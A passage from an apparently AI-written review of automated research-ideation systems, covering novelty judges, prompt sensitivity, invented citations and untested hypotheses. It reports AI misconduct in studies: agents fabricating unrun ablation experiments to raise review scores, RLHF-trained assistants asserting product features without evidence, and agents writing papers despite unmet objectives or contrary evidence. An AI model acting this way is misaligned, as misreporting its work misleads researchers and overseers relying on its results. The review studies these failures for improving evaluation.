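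The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The authors' questions came from finished papers and could reflect everything the authors had learned during the research, while the prompt told the models not to introduce themes from outside the papers they had read. With a looser prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, matching the authors' score. The experts still preferred the authors' questions 62% and 56% of the time, so narrowness cannot fully explain their preference. The Gemini judge rated the broader questions as less novel, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46.

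*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested judges on research ideas and found a different kind of leniency. It gave each judge an idea, a set of related papers and a five-point scale. The judges mostly answered 3 or 4, and they looked for some new aspect even in ideas that had none.

### Judged novelty and later research

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared a judge's scores with what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them it could retrieve papers published before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches to each idea. A matching paper earned up to 0.6 points for its citations and another 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference. Each idea received the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

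The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups nearly the same average score for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). By Jiang's measure, the ideas based on retrieved papers scored two and a half times as high as those written without retrieval (0.297 against 0.119). Yet the judge rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel (7.11 against 6.68).

Among the 100 ideas based on retrieved papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have less later impact (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation for the other 100 was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Jiang found that the judge tended to rate ambitious but vague proposals highly. It gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent AI systems, which matched no later paper. It gave only 7.33 to a specific plan for making image generators more efficient, which anticipated a paper that later received 53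 citations.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence against the judge than it appears. Jiang's measure, as Jiang acknowledges, gives higher scores to ideas that resemble work other people soon published, so an idea far ahead of its field would score zero. A perfect judge of novelty might give that idea its highest rating, which would also produce a negative correlation. The result does show that a high novelty rating was a poor predictor of which ideas researchers would pursue.

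The experiment has other weaknesses. The model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period that supplied the "future" papers, so it may have included some of them. The matching relied on embedding similarity, which can miss a shared method when two texts describe it in different words.

Jiang's judge overrated broad proposals, while the judges in Sinhahajari and colleagues' RQ-Bench favored narrow ones. Their instructions may explain the difference. The RQ-Bench judges were told to compare each question only with the supplied papers, which makes a specific new detail stand out. Jiang's judge rated each proposal by itself, so a proposal's ambition could more easily affect its rating. Both results fit a judge that responds to how an idea is presented, but they do not point to one fixed preference that a designer could correct for.

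### Confident wording

If judges respond to how an idea looks, claiming novelty might raise its score. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined this in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, using 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. They compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal novelty claims, such as "the first attempt" and "a novel approach", and found at least one in about 17.5% of the abstracts. Three versions of ChatGPT had scored the articles from 1 to 4 based on their titles and abstracts.

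In all four of the assessment's broad subject groups, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored higher than those without one, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on average. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, for example, abstracts with a phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigor. Abstracts that made more than one kind of claim, such as being first and using a novel method, scored even higher for originality.

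These differences are small, and the phrases may not have caused them, since an article that claims "the first evidence" may actually report it. To allow for this, Kousha and Thelwall compared each article's ChatGPT ranking with a ranking based on expert scores. Articles with novelty phrases ranked higher with ChatGPT than in the expert-based ranking in 33 of 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But the assessment's expert scores for individual articles had been deleted, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average for each university department. An unusually original article from an average department would look overrated on this comparison even if ChatGPT had scored it correctly.

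Experiments that change only the wording give better evidence that wording affects AI reviewers' scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) used language models to rewrite 120 conference submissions so that their novelty claims sounded more assertive or more cautious, then had five AI reviewers score the results. According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious versions generally lower, although the effect varied between reviewers. They also describe an experiment by L. Li and colleagues on 80 rejected papers, half of them AI-generated, in which AI reviewers gave higher ratings after the abstracts were rewritten to overclaim.

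A language model may respond to claims of novelty without recognizing novelty itself. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study by Machado of 139 research proposals submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT-4o was no more likely to choose them.

If a research-ideation system used a judge with this weakness to rank proposals, the judge would score a bold version of a proposal above a cautious one, and the system would keep the overclaimed version. The experiments show this weakness in reviews of research papers, but they don't test whether a generator's proposals become bolder over many rounds.

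### Training on human preferences

Overclaiming might also come from how developers train the models. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one full of qualifications, so the training teaches models to assert things by default.

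Some evidence suggests that reward models favor style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and automated judges on pairs of answers and found that they preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Their preferences on vagueness and jargon differed from people's in more than half of the cases.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training strengthens a related habit, sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, it does so when the model's agreeable answers receive a higher average reward than its other answers. If the same logic holds for claims of novelty, training would make them more frequent when

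average reward with the claim > average reward without it

That is a condition someone could measure, but the derivation concerns agreement with users and gives no figures for research proposals.

In the closest experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI assistants that helped customers choose products in a simulated shop. Each customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled whether the assistant had information that the cheapest product included it, information that it didn't, or no information either way. They compared the small model Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction.

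| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, an assistant with no information admitted its uncertainty 62.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% afterward. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These beliefs changed much less than its statements did. This suggests that the training weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers, without making it much more confused about the products.

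The row with no information most resembles a research proposal, where nobody yet knows whether the claim is true. But the result comes from a small, older model trained to satisfy customers immediately, and developers of current models also train them for honesty and accuracy. No published study appears to have compared research proposals from the same model before and after preference training, so there is no direct evidence that such training adds to overclaiming in research. Du and colleagues' measure of excess novelty would be well suited to this comparison.

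## Missing evidence that generated hypotheses do not flag

A generated hypothesis can read as complete even when it lacks a source, a control or a detail that a reader would need to judge it. Eight kinds of gap come up in research on AI-written science:

| Gap | What a generator might write in the invented example | What is missing | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closest earlier paper is absent | "Earlier work on long texts has focused on summaries." | A paper that used the same training to reduce invented citations, under another name | Describe the method in plain words and search for that |
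| A real source does not support the claim | "Longer training texts reduce invented citations," with a reference to a real paper about summaries | A passage in that paper about invented citations | Open the source and look for the passage |
| The link from cause to effect has no evidence | "Models invent citations because they lose track of long documents." | Evidence that losing track causes the errors | Ask what else could cause them, and whether anyone has tested it |
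| Contrary or null findings are absent | "Studies show that longer training texts improve accuracy." | Studies that found no improvement | Search for the same method together with "no effect" |
| The test cannot separate the hypothesis from its rivals | "We will count invented citations before and after the training." | A second model trained on the same texts in random order | Ask whether a rival explanation predicts the same result |
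| A necessary detail is unspecified | "Progressively longer texts" | The starting length, the final length and the schedule | Try to plan the first week of work |
| An expected result reads as a finding | "This training halves invented citations." | The experiment | Look for data or a source behind the number |
| The limits of the search are unstated | "No one has tried this." | The databases, queries and dates, and how much of each paper the system read | Look for a record of the search |

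No single study covers all eight gaps. The classification combines problems that researchers found in AI-written papers, research reports and proofs, in AI agents' working records and, less often, in hypotheses themselves. The first gap is the best measured in proposals. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed it in 12 of 50 AI-generated documents. Other studies have measured unsupported citations, untested hypotheses and models' failure to reject weak tests, though mostly outside generated proposals. The evidence for the remaining four gaps is mainly individual cases.

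### Sources that are missing, invented or misused

A long reference list can still omit the paper that matters most. Systems usually search for a topic before they have an idea, so the first search can't include the idea's mechanism. *ResearchStudio-Idea* adds a second search that uses terms from the candidate idea's mechanism and claim. A reader can do the same, replacing any invented names with plain descriptions.

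Some references do not exist. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, including their own. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems, such as moving data between clouds at the lowest cost, and every system used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit looked up every reference in academic databases and reran the code to check whether it reproduced the reported score. A language model also compared each paper's method section with the code, and counted a mismatch only when the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm. People checked every flagged reference, but only a sample of the method comparisons.

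| System | Invented references | Method section matched the code | Reported score reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 papers | 11 of 12 papers |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

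The number of invented references depended on where each system got its citations. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory, while the two systems with no invented references took their citations from database results. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were all the same entry, a real paper given the wrong title in a list supplied with the software.

Method sections failed to match the code for several reasons. AutoResearchClaw writes its paper in a separate stage that has no access to how the code works, so it made up algorithms to describe. ScientistOne's one mismatched paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and colleagues exclude The AI Scientist from this comparison because its design was poorly suited to these problems. Its submitted code contained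 tuning and experiment-tracking routines alongside the solution, and the language model that made the comparison flagged these as not matching the paper.

These rates come from finished papers and do not apply to hypotheses, which have no code or results to misreport and usually cite fewer works. The explanation for the invented references probably does apply, since a generator that writes references from memory could invent them at any stage.

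A real reference can also fail to support the sentence that cites it, and the audit's reference check did not cover this. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe such cases in a system that starts from one published paper, proposes an improvement, tests it and writes up the results. They chose the best of six generated papers for each of three starting papers and compared the text with the code and results. None of the three chosen papers cited a nonexistent work, but some references had little to do with the sentences that cited them. These were mostly papers the system had added itself after reading only their abstracts.

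Such errors are harder to find when several AI agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces a case in which one agent made up a technical procedure in its notes and attached links to real articles. A second agent restated the notes more vaguely and kept the links. Checking the final text against the notes would have found nothing wrong. In another case, an agent had real figures but credited them to a report that did not contain them, so a bad citation does not prove that the claim is false.

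Unsupported claims can be common in weaker models' writing. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model wrote research reports, and an automated judge found that even in the best setup, about 42% of its cited claims lacked support in the cited source. Larger models may do much better.

Extracting facts from only part of each paper can create false gaps in the literature. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that extracts facts from the first 12,000 characters of each paper, roughly 2,000 words. It then looks for missing connections, such as a method with no recorded test on a dataset that similar methods use. If a paper reports that test after the cutoff, the system may propose it as new. A reader could catch this only if the proposal disclosed how much of each paper the system had processed. ShadowMiner can at least label a hypothesis "unclear" instead of new.

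### Untested causes and missing alternatives

A causal step is easy to miss when it reads like background knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls the mathematical version "premise smuggling", in which a model asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation, as if everyone in the field accepted it. In a related case, a model appealed to a "standard" result that the mathematician who wrote the problem says has never been true.

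Experimental work has the same problem. When a new method scored well, Jr. AI Scientist wrote plausible but unsupported explanations of its success. The system keeps editing code until the result beats the original paper's, without testing why a change helped. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements may have been due to luck.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often generated hypotheses fail to flag missing evidence, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas, on tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum or working out the contents of a hidden circuit. They then classified the steps in the agents' records.

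| Pattern in the agents' records | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| The same, in tasks that required forming hypotheses | 63% |
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The agents had tools to run tests, but a generator often has to leave testing to others, so these figures do not measure the share of proposals with an untested causal link. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer models have overtaken all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the classifying, so it labeled some of its own work.

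Contrary findings are harder to count because many of them were never written down. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, use the term "negative space" for the experiments that would have refuted a claim but were never run or published. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found that generators rarely propose that something will have no effect, so they are unlikely to fill that space.

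A generator may also consider a rival explanation and then leave it out of its final answer. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark built from 988 finished documents, including scientific papers, accident reports and financial analyses. The researchers removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it. In one setup, the models could first work through analytic techniques such as comparing competing hypotheses. In several of the records the researchers inspected, a model identified multiple plausible explanations during this analysis but kept only a few in its final answer.

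This could matter a good deal to readers, who see one explanation and cannot tell that the system found others. But the researchers did not count how often this happened. In the scientific cases, the system was also asked for only one main hypothesis, so the format left little room for alternatives.

### Weak tests, vague plans and premature results

A planned test is useful only if the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results. One way to express this is the ratio

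*P*(result | hypothesis) / *P*(result | rival)

which compares how likely the result would be under each explanation. In the invented example, suppose that invented citations would probably fall by half if the order of the texts mattered (a chance of 0.8), but also if any extra training helped (0.7). The ratio is then about 1.1, so the expected result would barely favor the hypothesis. Now add a second model that receives the same texts in random order. If the rival explanation gives only a 0.1 chance that the first model will clearly beat the second, the ratio rises to 8. These numbers are only illustrative, but a proposal that leaves out the second model has a gap that no amount of data will fill.

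Miyai and colleagues saw a similar problem in code. Their system tried to improve a method that separates images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones by adjusting each image's score using statistics from its batch. But the test program put only familiar or only unfamiliar images in each batch, so those statistics revealed which kind each image was. The better results could have come from this leak rather than from a better method. The researchers say an expert in the field would have recognized the mistake immediately.

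Vague hypotheses are difficult to test. In HypoArena, weaker models often merged several mechanisms into one hypothesis or wrote hypotheses too general to check. The judge's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale hardly revealed these differences, since 95% to 98% of the ratings in the scientific areas were 4 or higher. The differences became clearer when the judge compared two models' answers directly. Jr. AI Scientist's papers had a related fault. One did not properly explain a parameter of its method, and another described an optional step that the program never used.

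The same papers described minor experiments that the system had never run, though its instructions prohibited this. When an AI reviewer noted during development that a draft had too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made up the studies, and the review score rose. A clear, detailed summary of the real results reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

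A generated hypothesis can hide missing evidence by stating a prediction in the present tense, such as "this training halves invented citations". In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during training by reducing the generator's reward when an idea invents a research gap, misrepresents earlier work or presents an expected outcome as an established result. They also rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring its appeal, so that persuasive wording can't earn extra reward. Their main results measure which ideas researchers preferred, not how much the penalty reduced overclaiming.

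### How often models approve flawed plans

If a generator's own model could recognize a weak test, the system could fix the plan before anyone saw it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It started with 35,209 papers submitted from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately. It kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed, then labeled those with an average soundness score of at least 3 as sound and those with at most 2 as flawed. Excluding the papers in between left 1,099, of which 641 were sound and 458 flawed.

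The researchers next isolated the flaws that someone could see before any experiment. A language model turned each paper back into a proposal that included the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. Another model compared each claim in the proposal with passages from the paper, and the researchers discarded proposals in which fewer than 70% of the claims had support.

The reviewers, however, had read the full papers, so some low scores might reflect disappointing results. To address this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Going by the published percentages, they agreed with the reviewers' labels on about 260. In most of the others, they found a flaw in a proposal that the reviewers' scores had marked as sound.

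Twelve language models then classified the proposals, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that was not clearly strong.

| Model and prompt | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% |
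| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% |

If half of a system's proposals were flawed, 45% of those that the average model approved with the standard prompt would still be flawed. The strict prompt would lower this to 35%, but it would also reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. A rule based only on a proposal's length averaged 61% accuracy across the flawed and sound groups, compared with 59% for the average model with the standard prompt. The rule had some advantage because it was tested on the same labeled proposals used to set its cutoff.

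The models also approved 64.8% of the proposals that the 12 researchers considered flawed, so the reviewers' labels do not fully explain the optimism. On 396 proposals, a system that searches earlier papers approved 66% of the flawed ones at its strictest setting, compared with 93% for the standard prompt without a search. However, it also rejected 27% of the sound proposals, compared with 2% for the standard prompt.

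Models do respond to obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Models often approved plans with more ordinary flaws, sometimes after identifying those flaws. One proposal claimed that a speech-processing method would be more efficient but listed no measure of computing time or memory. GPT-5.4 called this omission important and still approved the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the planned experiments might cover efficiency implicitly. Ho and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to familiar datasets and comparisons, and may take "sound" to mean only that a plan has no fatal flaw.

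The proposals came from human-written papers, so the benchmark measures how well models recognize gaps, not how often generators leave them. It covers only machine learning. Only one researcher judged each of the 327 proposals, so the benchmark also doesn't measure how well a second expert would have done.

### Which gaps a system could detect by itself

Some gaps are visible from the proposal alone, such as an efficiency claim with no measurement, a missing length for the training texts, or a prediction presented as a result. Other gaps show up in the system's files, which can include its queries, the portion of each paper it read and the rival explanations it dropped. If the system has the text of a retrieved paper, it can also check whether a cited passage exists and whether the paper contains a contrary result.

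Models do not always act on the evidence they have. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by AI agents to solve open research problems. Agents sometimes accepted results despite contradictory evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote the paper anyway. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) withdrew or reversed the evidence in data-analysis tasks and found that agents often kept their original answers. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on a measure of whether their answers depended on the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that they had been relying on prior knowledge of the genes.

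If the system's own papers don't include the closest precedent, or the study that found no effect, finding it requires a search outside them. The generator cannot name a paper it has not seen, but it can disclose that it read only 20 papers or searched only one database. The wider search may also fail. The one Phan and colleagues tested missed most of the works reviewers had cited.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that agents can produce experimental designs with flaws that "no retrieval step would catch", because the fault is in the reasoning, not in a missing source. If a laboratory tried the idea, found no effect and never published the result, a literature search will not find that either. Someone would have to ask the people who work on the problem or repeat the experiment.

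## Novelty checks that judge a whole idea

Most automated novelty checks read a whole proposal and return a single verdict. Designers have put much of their effort into finding the right earlier papers for the judge to read, but recent tests suggest that the wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more.

### From search queries to a verdict

The usual check has five steps. A language model writes search queries based on the proposal, and a database such as Semantic Scholar returns papers for each query. The system narrows the results to a short list. A judge then compares the proposal with the titles and abstracts on that list and gives a verdict, often with a brief explanation.

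The check can overlook a relevant paper during searching, filtering or judging. For the invented hypothesis about training on progressively longer texts, the model might search for "progressively longer training texts" and "invented citations", while an earlier paper calls the same things a "length curriculum" and "fabricated references". If a broader query does find that paper, a filter may rank it below others that share more of the proposal's words. If the paper reaches the judge, its abstract may not mention the relevant experiment, or the judge may mistake a trivial difference for a new contribution.

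These losses compound, so if a precedent has an 80% chance of surviving each of three stages (search, filter and comparison), the whole check catches it about 51% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for an empty search, a verdict of "novel" would then lower the chance that a precedent exists from 50% to only about 33%, even if the check never rejected a new idea by mistake.

### The AI Scientist's repeated search

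The AI Scientist's model writes one search query at a time, reads the results, and then either searches again or decides whether the idea is novel. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an early version of the system. Each query returned up to ten papers from Semantic Scholar, with abstracts and publication details, and the model could search up to ten times. If it found no clear match, it labeled the idea novel. The system also gave its own idea a novelty score, but only the label affected what it did next.

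Beel and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o on the topic of energy-efficient recommender systems. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system proposed ten more. It labeled all 12 novel, although several were well known. One of its proposals was micro-batching, an established technique that processes training data in small portions. One of the seeds was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing a model with less computation.

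Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching, but that can't be the only problem. When the system wrote its paper on e-fold cross-validation, it failed to cite existing papers that used that exact name and were available on Semantic Scholar. Either it never searched for the name or it didn't use the results.

The test covered only 12 ideas on one topic, and in earlier trials the system had sometimes labeled an idea as not novel. Some of the ideas may also have been new to recommender systems, even if they weren't new to machine learning in general. The test is good evidence that the loop could miss well-known work, but it can't show how often it did.

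The loop also needs a default verdict for when the model never reaches a decision. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) says in one passage that an undecided idea counts as novel and in another that it counts as not novel. In the paper's test, the AI Scientist's prompt produced no decision on 18 of the 32 ideas, so their verdicts depended on the default.

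### The Idea Novelty Checker

Shahid and colleagues built their own system, the Idea Novelty Checker, to improve both the search and the comparison. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes keywords and possible paper titles based on the idea, and the system searches Semantic Scholar for them.
2. A second search uses the full text of the idea to find similar passages, each about 500 words long, in other papers.
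3. The system converts the idea and the papers into embeddings and keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
4. GPT-4o re-ranks these papers by facet. Papers that match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application come first, followed by papers with the same application and purpose, and then by weaker matches. The top ten remain.
5. A judge reads the idea and the ten titles and abstracts, along with 15 examples that experts have labeled and explained. It returns "novel" or "not novel" and gives its reasons.

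The passage search makes up for a weakness of keyword search. *Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024), which describes an ideation tool that includes the checker, gives the example of an idea about using citations to suggest scientific innovations. A keyword search for "scientific innovation" returns relevant papers, but also unrelated ones that happen to use the phrase.

The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A new combination of these or a new application also counts. This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, if an earlier paper had used longer and longer training texts to reduce invented citations, a proposal to repeat that work with a different evaluation would count as novel.

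Shahid and Radensky labeled the examples themselves. In the first round, they sorted 51 ideas into three levels of novelty and disagreed on 17, partly because they drew on knowledge beyond the supplied papers. In the second, they used two categories, considered only the ten retrieved papers, and disagreed on eight of 51. The stricter rule made the labels more consistent, but an idea labeled "novel" in the second round was new only relative to those ten papers.

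The reported gain of about 13% comes from a test on 32 of these labeled ideas. Shahid and colleagues gave each system's prompt the same ten papers per idea, so the test compared the prompts, not the searches. They measured each system's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Prompt, all with GPT-4o | Correct verdicts | Kappa |
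|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker | 81% | 0.59 |
| Si and colleagues' system | 78% | 0.52 |
| The AI Scientist | 47% | 0.05 |

The checker's kappa of 0.59 is about 13% higher than the 0.52 for Si and colleagues' prompt, but the checker got only one more of the 32 ideas right, 26 (81%) compared with 25 (78%). It also had an advantage, because the same two people labeled both its examples and the test ideas. Changing the model made a larger difference than switching between the two best prompts. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, the kappa for Si and colleagues' prompt fell from 0.52 to 0.19.

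A separate test gives stronger support for the re-ranking step. It used 58 ideas that were not novel, including 45 from published papers. The full system recognized 52 of the 58 as not novel, but only eight when Shahid and colleagues replaced the facet-based re-ranking with ranking by general relevance. The two versions shared about eight of their ten papers on average, so the few that differed presumably included the decisive ones. The test contained no novel ideas, so it can't show how often the full system would wrongly reject one, and a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

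Radensky and colleagues compared the tool with and without its checker in a study of 17 researchers, who each had five minutes to assess two ideas. The checker did not significantly increase the researchers' confidence in their own novelty judgments, but they tended to revise their opinion of an idea more when the checker called it "not novel". That verdict gives a person much more to check than a positive one, because it comes with specific papers to look up.

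### Mixing similarity with judgment

Some systems rely partly on a calculation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, describe a benchmark in which a judge first rates an idea's novelty from 0 to 5. The system then retrieves related papers, measures how similar their meaning is to the idea's, and converts this into a second score on which greater similarity means less novelty. It combines the two:

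final score = 0.7 × similarity score + 0.3 × judge score

Wang and colleagues give similarity more weight because they consider it more objective. They keep the judge's score to capture what similarity misses.

Under these weights, the judge can do little to correct a misleading similarity score. Suppose that a proposal copies a known method but renames every part, as the "resonance graph" proposal did. Its similarity score might be 4.5, because the wording matches no earlier paper, while a judge that recognizes the method gives it 1. The final score is then 3.45, on the novel side of the scale. Now suppose that another proposal describes a new mechanism in its field's standard vocabulary. With a similarity score of 1.5 and a judge score of 4.5, its final score is 2.4, lower than the first proposal's, even though the judge was right about both.

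These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Shahid and colleagues found that embedding similarity alone detected only six of their 58 old ideas, and in RQ-Bench it would have filtered out the human authors' questions before the machine-written ones. LigBench draws on conference reviews that scored papers for overall quality, contribution and soundness. It tested judges on 269 pairs of papers using those three scores, not novelty, so the test can't show whether 0.7 and 0.3 are good weights.

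### Verdicts that change with the wording

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of how far to trust novelty verdicts. The labels come from reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which reviewers called a contribution new or not new, and a person who checked 50 of these passages agreed with the model's classification of 47.

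A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. For low-novelty papers, the researchers reversed these conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones. The judges read only the abstracts, from which a language model had removed the experimental results.

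A second set paired the same 154 novel papers with 154 generated ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each idea in one attempt, given only the research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than its paired paper.

The judges were three GPT models and three Claude models, all with training data that ended before the conference's submission deadline. For single verdicts, each judge answered three times whether an idea was novel enough for a leading AI conference, and the majority answer counted. For paired verdicts, each judge chose the more novel of two ideas six times, three times with the ideas in each order. A tie counted as a failure.

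With the standard instructions, the judges chose correctly in 74% to 84% of pairs of human-written papers. These pairs should have been easy, since the two papers in each came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. When one idea in each pair was AI-generated, accuracy ranged from 40% to 86%, depending on the judge.

The wording of the instructions could matter even more than the choice of judge. These are GPT-5.4's results on the 154 pairs of a novel paper and a generated idea:

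| What the prompt did | Chose the human idea | Chose the generated idea | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined novelty and warned against trivial combinations | 77.9% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| Defined novelty without the warnings | 68.2% | 27.9% | 3.9% |
| Said that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not | 93.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Said that reviewers had judged one idea more novel than the other | 59.7% | 34.4% | 5.8% |
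| Asked only which idea was novel | 40.9% | 49.4% | 9.7% |

The fifth prompt is nearly identical to the third, but it leaves out the sentence about the reviewers and asks which idea "is novel" instead of which one is "judged as novel". These changes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

The third and fourth prompts both mention reviewers, but the fourth scores far below the third, so the mention of reviewers can't explain the difference by itself. Unlike the others, the third prompt explicitly tells the judge that one of the ideas is not novel. A judge that rarely calls an idea unoriginal might check more closely for faults when told that one idea has them. Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

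Writing style doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers rewrote all the ideas as short plans in the same format, and GPT-5.4's accuracy still fell from 90.3% with the third prompt to 22.1% with the fifth.

A developer who tested judges only on pairs of human papers could easily miss this weakness. On those pairs, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change of prompt, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would therefore have seemed the more stable judge, but it was much less stable once generated ideas were involved.

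The prompt can determine which research-ideation system looks better. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the standard prompt, the Sonnet 4.5 judge preferred the stronger model's ideas in 38% of pairs. That share rose to 67% with the prompt that said reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. When a paper reports more novel ideas based on one judge and one prompt, the prompt may therefore explain the result.

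### How much the labels matter

The weakest part of the experiment is its assumption that every generated idea was less novel than the human paper it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, had gotten 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor judged the human paper more novel every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

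That is reassuring, but it is one person's opinion of 30 pairs. The assumption is also less safe for stronger generators, which the researchers used in some additional tests. The labels for human papers are based on reviewers' opinions, which may be mistaken, whereas Liu and colleagues' disguised papers have a definite right answer.

The instability does not depend on the labels. If a judge picks one idea under one prompt and the other idea under a similar prompt, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Some of the prompts ask the judge to predict what reviewers thought, which is a slightly different task from judging novelty and could explain some changes in verdict. But the first two prompts in the table differ only in their warnings, and removing the warnings lowered the accuracy of all six judges on pairs with a generated idea.

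### More searching, more reasoning and dedicated checkers

More reasoning made little difference. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from high to low lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Giving a judge five related abstracts raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 16 points on pairs with a generated idea, but had little effect on most other judges.

To test whether the search was too weak, Sternlicht and colleagues gave unlimited web searches to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges. They scored its single verdicts with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on novel and non-novel ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78 out of 100, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

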